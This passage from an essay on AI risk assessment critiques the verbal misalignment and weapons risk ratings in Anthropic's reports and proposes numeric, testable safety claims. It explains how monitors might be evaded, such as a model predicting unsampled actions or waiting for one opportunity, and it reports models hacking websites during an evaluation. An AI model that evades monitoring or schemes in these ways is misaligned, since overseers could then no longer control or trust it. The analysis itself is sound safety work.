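| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Likely to work |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat likely to work |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, together with harm | Low, together with probability | Likely to work |

Thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity. By the chain rule, it holds even if the factors depend on one another. The last factor has to be a share of the harm, not of the incidents. Suppose mitigation stops 99 incidents that would each have done one unit of harm, but misses one that does 1,000 units. It stops 99% of the incidents but only 9% of the harm. Evidence that monitors catch most misbehaviour is therefore of little use for estimating this factor if the most harmful actions are also the hardest to detect.

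The words are enough to show which factors each part of the argument depends on. A critic who doubts the case on pervasive misalignment can point to the factor in that row that looks too low. This makes the August argument much easier to examine than a bare statement that several unlikely things would have to happen together.

However, these verbal ratings can't be combined into a total. Suppose "very low" means 1% to 15%, the range used earlier for "very unlikely", and "somewhat likely to work" means that mitigation prevents 50% to 70% of the harm. For pervasive misalignment, multiplying the probability by the share of harm that remains gives 0.3% to 7.5%. The total also depends on the expected harm, which Anthropic doesn't rate. If the misalignment always caused a catastrophe when mitigation failed, the whole range would be above the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example.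 For the top of the range to fall below that threshold, fewer than one in 75 mitigation failures would have to lead to catastrophe.

One assumption affects almost every row. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine its oversight without detection, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. An analyst could give the possibility of such capabilities a separate term, as the beta-factor model does for shared causes. If there were a 10% chance of strong covert capabilities, and a 5% chance of catastrophe in that case, the term would be 0.5%. More evidence about the other claims would reduce this term only if that evidence still held for a model good at concealment.

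Thezvi also disputes the claim that mitigation is somewhat likely to work against unknown pervasive misalignment. If misalignment is pervasive and still unknown, Anthropic's tests and monitors have already missed it, so they are less likely to stop the harm. Anthropic rates mitigation lower in this row than in the others, but "somewhat likely" may still be too high.

### Four likely steps to mitigation

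For some threats, Anthropic gives a more detailed argument that mitigation is likely to work. It applies to reversible harm from the company's own use of its models, and excludes cases where a model quietly makes less effort than it could. The argument has four steps, each of which is likely if the ones before it hold:

1. A model that does harm will make many attempts.
2. Many of these attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors it.
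3. Anthropic will detect at least one.
4. It will then act in time to prevent the harm.

Each extra condition here makes the protection less likely, whereas in most safety arguments it makes a disaster less likely. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%. To reach 80% for the whole chain, each step would need about 95%. Readers may well miss the difference between the probability of each step and that of the whole chain, as people did in Bar-Hillel's bets on marbles.

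The 41% is a lower limit on the chance of preventing the harm, because prevention doesn't require all four steps. A model might make only one attempt and fail, or an employee might notice something by accident. But Anthropic's argument, as presented, covers only the four-step chain. If prevention worked 41% of the time instead of 80%, 59% of the harm would remain instead of 20%, and the risk would be about three times higher.

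The chance of detection depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a monitor reads a random quarter of a model's actions and recognises half of the harmful ones it reads. It has a 12.5% chance of catching a single attempt and a 74% chance of catching at least one of ten. If the model can tell which actions the monitor won't read, it may make all ten attempts with no chance of being caught.

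According to thezvi, Anthropic's monitors cover some kinds of use fully and others only by sampling, and Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps. A second filter, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, also removed most of the true cases in two instances. Staff then review about 50 cases a week. These limits don't make detection unlikely when a model misbehaves often and carelessly, but the first step of the argument depends on the assumption that a model will misbehave that way. A model that understood the consequences of discovery might wait for one good opportunity, like the patient attackers in Brown and Cox's example.

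Thezvi also doubts what would happen after detection, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour and might mistake an early attempt at something worse for more of the same. He also cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered the problem only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of its records.

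### Pathways that are not on the list

The eight pathways in the August report include poisoning the data used to train future models, copying a model out of the company and undermining decisions in governments. Anthropic argues that the risk from anything else is low because it has thought carefully about the possibilities and found no others as important.

Thezvi considers the list useful but not good enough for this purpose. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then prepared defences for them, so success against those eight is weak evidence that the defences would stop a danger nobody foresaw. A better test would be to have outsiders write pathways without seeing the defences, then check how many the defences would stop.

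Anthropic's 2025 report on Opus 4 listed nine pathways, its February 2026 reports listed eight, and its April update on Mythos Preview listed six. The February reports dropped sabotage of the developer through leaks. In 2025, Anthropic had called this the pathway it was least able to rule out, though also the one furthest from direct catastrophic harm. The April list was shorter because few people outside the company could use Mythos Preview.

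Leaving out a remote pathway may be sensible, but its risk still belongs in the term for pathways not on the list. Anthropic should therefore say more about that term as the list gets shorter. It would be good to answer here the question that the Lewis review raised about nuclear plants, which is whether the omitted pathways could together double the total.

Anthropic treats deliberately engineered misalignment separately and rates its risk "low". It argues that it would be hard to build a capable hidden flaw into a model without detection, and that someone who tried would rarely have a motive to cause a catastrophe. Thezvi replies that a person without that motive could still plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and accidentally cause much greater harm.

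### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its overall misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic believed its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

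Raising a risk estimate because of uncertainty can be correct even if the main argument hasn't changed. Suppose the argument has a 95% chance of being sound, in which case the risk is 0.01%, and a 5% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 2%. The average risk is 0.11%, and most of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If a few surprising incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 15%, the average rises to 0.31%, even if none of the incidents was a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would arise only if someone trained a model to have it.

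But the total could not have been "very low" in any case. Thezvi notes that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total must be at least as large as each of its parts. If the ratings had been numbers, someone would probably have noticed the inconsistency when adding them up.

Readers also have trouble keeping track of the rating terms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary, says the rating for automated research "stays" at "low", but Anthropic's rating in February was "very low". Either the rating had risen or the blogger had confused the two terms. The summary also reports that Anthropic was noticeably less sure of its case on this threat because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

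### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses different kinds of argument for the two weapons threats. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 knew a great deal about biology and chemistry. The low rating for known kinds of weapons therefore depended heavily on safeguards, including classifiers, vetting of users exempt from them, and searches for widely available ways around them. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, had fewer protections but was also noticeably less capable.

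A rating for the company has to cover both models. An attacker using Opus 4.6 would have to get past its safeguards, while one using Sonnet 4 would have to succeed with weaker help. Safeguards on the stronger model don't limit the risk from the weaker one, as with the stolen copy in the earlier fault tree.

For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic relied mainly on a single condition. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced group create one or give novices enough help to do so. An argument from one condition avoids the problem of dependence between conditions, but this one no longer holds once a model can provide that help. Anthropic would then have to rely on safeguards for this threat too.

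Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk from new kinds of weapons higher, as "low" with substantial uncertainty. It defines this threat as one that could do far more damage than COVID-19 and calls it inherently uncertain. The higher rating may therefore reflect greater harm, greater uncertainty or a higher probability, and it doesn't show how much each contributes.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known kinds of weapons from "very low", the rating it gave in February, to "low", after finding that its classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms for eleven months. The February argument had assumed the safeguards were running. The Next Web described the change as a downgrade of Anthropic's safety verdict. Nobody outside the company can tell from the two ratings whether the estimated risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

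### Why Anthropic gives no overall number

In the 2025 report, Anthropic said it did not understand the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. In August, it similarly said that the probabilities for the threat from automated research were hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

These are good reasons not to publish a single precise figure, but weaker reasons to publish no figures at all, because a company whose experts disagree can report how far apart their estimates are. If half of them put the risk at about 0.01% and the other half at 2%, readers would learn something important from those figures that they couldn't learn from the word "low".

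Verbal risk ratings don't produce agreement either. Thezvi accepted many of Anthropic's individual claims in the August report, at least for now, but was inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He said he knew of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "low" from "medium", so he and Anthropic could disagree about the rating without disagreeing about the risk.

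## Whether numbers make the claim better, and how to state it

Anthropic used words for its overall risk ratings partly because its staff could not agree on a probability. Regulators have not settled whether verbal ratings are enough. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what the state of the art would be.

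### What a reviewer can check

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an invented case with numbers. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people, and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The main claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products.

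The figure is a target, not a result. Barrett and colleagues list its missing derivation among the open doubts, and RobotCorp would still have to gather most of the evidence. They divide the target like this:

| Source of harm | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent (secretly pursuing aims of its own) | 1 in 40,000 |
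| **Total** | **1 in 10,000** |

Every possible harm belongs in exactly one row, so a reviewer can add the rows. If each row contained only "very unlikely", nobody could tell whether the total was acceptable.

Numbers also let a reader find a gap in this case by subtraction. A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' code or by acting on RobotCorp's own systems. Barrett and colleagues allow 1 in 40,000 for the first route alone, which is the whole allowance for scheming and leaves nothing for the second. They acknowledge that they have not yet divided the allowance between the two.

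Numbers also make dependence between failures easier to see. Suppose the chance that the agent tries to sabotage the code is 1 in 100, the chance that code review misses the sabotage is 1 in 20, and the chance that the robot's physical limits then fail to prevent harm is 1 in 20. These made-up figures multiply to 1 in 40,000, which equals the allowance. But an agent that can fool reviewers may also know which dangerous movements the physical limits allow. If that raises the last figure to 1 in 4, the result is 1 in 8,000, five times the allowance. A reviewer can then ask which figure the author meant and why.

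Analysts can record such relationships in a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event for every combination of outcomes of the events that directly influence it. Jackson and colleagues note that some simpler models of cyber risk treat the factors as independent or only weakly related. In a Bayesian network, though, an event with four yes-or-no influences needs 16 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which would come from expert judgement.

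A third advantage is that other people can later check numbers against what happened. If a developer gives each of 50 separate test failures a 10% chance and 15 of them happen, its estimates were probably too low. Catastrophes are too rare to check estimates of them this way, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests checking what the same model predicts about smaller, more common disasters. RobotCorp could plant harmful changes in its code and compare the share that review catches with the share it had assumed.

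### Numbers without failure records

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the best short answer to the obvious objection that nobody has the data. It points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from expert judgement, and that decision-makers have nothing better when doing nothing is also a choice. A company that releases a system under a 0.1% risk limit has already acted as though the risk is below that limit. Writing down an estimate lets others question that judgement, though it doesn't make a precise figure credible.

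*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, with the evidence and assumptions for each one written down. It argues that engineers can't break a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid, and that the system may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

This is a good reason to distrust a long list of precise factors, but it is an equally good reason to distrust the verbal claim. An author who can't list the ways a system might fail has no basis for saying that failure would require four particular conditions to coincide.

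Multiplying probability ranges widens them, as it does with readings of "unlikely". If the range for each of four conditions spans one order of magnitude, the range for their product spans four orders of magnitude. An author therefore needs evidence that narrows at least some of the ranges, or a separate estimate of the whole combination to compare with the product.

### Confidence in a claim

A number can describe either the risk or confidence in the argument about the risk. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the second kind to a weather forecaster's record. A forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20 can say, "It will be sunny, and I am 95% confident."

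They tried to calculate such a figure for a small part of a safety case on cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would take its AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This required the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within the next five, and shut the system down within one more. Counting the assumptions that connected these steps and their evidence, the argument had seven components. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component.

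Barrett and colleagues used two formulas to combine confidence levels. The first multiplies them, which assumes independence. The second adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. This is a lower Fréchet bound and does not assume independence, although they say it does. With lower, made-up confidence levels, the first formula gave 20% and the second gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

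Here, dependence often makes the true figure higher than the product of the separate probabilities. If one capable team handles detection, revision and shutdown, all three may well succeed together. Multiplying also penalises thorough authors, because each extra claim that is less than certain lowers the result, just as extra stages lower a forecast. Analysts can correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective.

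They also tried using several AI models in place of the experts who supply the probabilities. This procedure is easy to repeat, but if the models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement adds little evidence.

### Implausible results

The strongest evidence against these confidence calculations comes from a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). It found that the inventors of published methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a test. Rushby (2017) says Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals and got implausible results from every proposal by altering the inventors' own examples. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

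Nobody has shown that safety claims given 97% confidence are true 97% of the time, which is a serious objection to a sentence such as "we are 97% confident in this safety case". The objection is weaker for estimates of how often a pump fails or a safeguard misses a request, because engineers can count those events. It doesn't favour words over numbers either, since nobody has shown that claims described as "very unlikely" to fail are reliable.

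Practitioners are sceptical too. Of 19 people interviewed for a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had negative views of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view. The main worry was that a single number can't reliably represent qualitative evidence. The interviews didn't measure the methods' accuracy.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, shares Haddon-Cave's concern that safety cases lead engineers to look for support for the conclusion they need. She argues that engineers should try to show how the system could be dangerous. Numbers wouldn't remove this bias, but a second team could help by making its own estimate without seeing the first. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that one group try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate danger, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work.

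### Settling doubts before adding numbers

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, calculates confidence only after an argument has been checked, mainly to compare different versions of it. The argument's author first checks that it is logically valid and well supported. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that could undermine the argument, and the author tries to answer them. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect Graydon and Holloway's findings to apply, because the method puts numbers only on arguments that have passed these checks, and its formulas are cautious.

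This order makes sense because a better estimate for disguised requests won't help if an author has forgotten about stolen copies of a model. Giving a claim 90% confidence while a known objection is unanswered also makes the objection easier to overlook.

But deciding that a doubt is small enough to accept already requires a rough idea of its size. If 200 remaining doubts each have at most a 0.1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right could be as high as 20%, or it could be 0.1% if they all depend on the same uncertain assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the accumulation of small doubts as one reason not to take the calculated totals literally. The accumulation may be real, though, so an author who leaves out the numbers should at least explain why the doubts overlap. The best time to add numbers is after reviewers have challenged the argument but before anyone accepts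 the remaining doubts.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the reasoning behind it is correct. Ord and colleagues add the possibility that it isn't:

P(harm) = P(harm given sound reasoning) × P(sound) + P(harm given flawed reasoning) × P(flawed)

Neither term can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the second one. If the reasoning has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the harm would then have a 1% chance of happening, the total is at least 1 in 10,000, even if multiplying ten small factors gives 1 in 10 billion.

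In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. Improving the original figure would barely change that total.

Flaws are common enough for this to matter. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments also have more places for a mistake. Physicists used about 30 steps to show that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about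 a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw in its safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people could only observe a world that had survived. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year. An argument can therefore be flawed even if its conclusion is right, so the formula needs a separate probability of harm for the case where the argument is flawed.

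That probability is usually the hardest part to estimate. One approach is to ask what the author would have believed without the argument. For a new AI model, the author might start from the record of earlier models and then adjust for the new model's greater abilities.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. A physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider said the probability of a black-hole disaster there was below 10⁻⁴⁰. For that to be the overall probability, the second term in the formula would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning were only one in a trillion, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻²⁸.

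The physicists' published analysis was more persuasive than that number because it gave several arguments, each later one covering some of the cases in which the one before it fails. The physicists argued that any black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they should also keep their electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. If they could lose their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All of these arguments depend on physics that could be wrong.

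Doubt about an argument can raise a risk estimate of one in a billion a great deal but can hardly lower it. If the estimate is 50%, doubt might just as easily lower it as raise it. Argument error therefore matters most when the claimed probability is tiny. The AI example's 0.3% would increase by only about 0.01 percentage points if the argument had a 1% chance of being flawed and a flaw carried a 1% chance of harm.

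Another objection is that the reasoning could forbid anything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. AI misuse has plausible mechanisms, so this reply doesn't remove the concern about misuse.

### The conservative bound

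A cautious author can assume the worst about the cases in which the argument fails. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) provides a bound for this worst case. Its premise is "the inevitability of uncertainty", meaning that an expert can rarely be certain of a safety claim.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure probability is below y. At worst, the failure probability is just under y if the expert is right, and failure is certain if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most:

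(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

| Confidence | Claimed failure probability | Failure probability this supports |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | below 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 99% | below 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | below 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | below 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A developer that is 95% confident its safeguards fail less than once in 1,000 requests can therefore support only a failure rate of about 5% from that statement alone. In the last two rows, claiming a failure probability 1,000 times lower with the same confidence only halves the supported figure.

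RobotCorp could support its target this way by claiming a risk below 1 in 20,000, but it would need to be about 99.995% confident in that claim. Barrett and colleagues thought even 95% confidence would be hard to reach for a small part of a safety case.

The bound is often far too pessimistic, because a flawed argument rarely makes disaster certain. If RobotCorp could show that harm would have at most a 1% chance even if its main argument failed, it would need only about 99.5% confidence. Good evidence for physical limits that work whatever the software does might be enough to show this, and could help the company more than further work on its estimate of the agent's behaviour.

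### Rewriting the four-condition claim

The original claim about the AI system was that an attack needs four conditions, which are very unlikely to coincide. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. The first step is therefore to define the harm and the period. The harm here is an attack that kills at least 1,000 people and would have failed without the system's help. The period is the 12 months after release, and an attack counts if the attacker got the help in that time, even if the attack happens later.

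The author then defines the conditions so that they cover every user and every attempt:

- A: at least one person or group seriously seeks such help during the year.
- B: at least one of them gets dangerous answers, however many tries it takes.
- C: for at least one of those who succeed, the answers fill a gap that would have stopped the attack.
- D: at least one of the people in C completes the weapon and carries out the attack.

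Each condition concerns only people who met the previous one, so the order tells researchers whom to study. The author can now estimate each probability given the earlier conditions. These illustrative figures are for someone who disguises a request:

| Condition | Low | Middle | High | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 80% | Police cases and banned accounts |
| B given A | 3% | 7% | 15% | Testers who can retry for weeks and open new accounts |
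| C given A and B | 10% | 20% | 40% | Trials using the answers that got through |
| D given A, B and C | 10% | 30% | 50% | Harmless laboratory tasks for people like those who got through |
| **All four** | **0.006%** | **0.21%** | **2.4%** | |

Next, the author names the shared causes and explains how the estimates account for them. Skilled attackers are better at both disguising requests and finishing the physical work, which is why D is 30% rather than the 5% found among everyone who tries. A newly published trick for bypassing the safeguards could help every attacker at once, so testers have to repeat their work when one appears. A single setting could turn off several safeguards, which creates a separate pathway.

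The author then adds the other pathways, counting each possible attack under the pathway that supplied the decisive help. For a stolen copy, the middle estimates are 50%, 3%, 40% and 30%. C is higher than before because the attacker can keep asking questions. For a pathway with the safeguards off, B is 1% and the other estimates are the same as for a stolen copy.

| Pathway | Low | Middle | High |
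|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised request | 0.006% | 0.21% | 2.4% |
| Stolen copy | 0.002% | 0.18% | 1.2% |
| Route with the safeguards off | 0.0004% | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| Pathways not on the list | 0% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| **Total** | **0.008%** | **0.5%** | **5%** |

The fourth row is a guess, but a reader who thinks it is too low can replace it and add up the column again. The high total assumes every estimate is at its upper end, so it is an upper limit, not a prediction.

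The author also sets a floor of 0.01% for the total, based on a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed and a 1% chance of harm if it is. The low total is slightly below this floor, so the author reports 0.01% instead. Applying the floor to each pathway would count the same doubt several times.

Finally, the author says what would refute the claim. If attackers got past the safeguards in more than 45 of 200 realistic tests, the upper estimate of 15% for B would almost certainly be too low. If well over half of suitable volunteers completed a realistic substitute for the laboratory work, the upper estimate for D would be in doubt. A year without an attack would prove very little, since its probability is 99.99% if the lowest estimate of the risk is right and 95% if the highest is.

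### The claim before and after

Before:

> An attack would require a motivated person, a failure of the safeguards, useful help and successful laboratory work, and all four are very unlikely to occur together.

After, with illustrative numbers:

> We estimate a 0.5% chance (about 1 in 200) that help from this system in the 12 months after release will enable an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Our range is 0.01% to 5%. The estimate covers all users and repeated attempts, through disguised requests, stolen copies and routes where safeguards are off. It includes a small allowance for pathways we have missed. We estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had happened. The main causes that affect more than one step are attackers' skill, new ways around the safeguards, and settings that turn off several safeguards at once. We do not claim a risk below 0.01%, because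 our reasoning may be wrong. We will withdraw this estimate if more than 45 of 200 realistic test attacks get past the safeguards, or if we find an unprotected route we had not counted. The estimate expires when we change the model, its tools or its safeguards.

The new version is less reassuring, because its middle estimate is five times the 0.1% threshold. It also shows the developer that blocking every disguised request would still leave a risk of 0.29%, so they can't meet the threshold without making the model harder to steal.
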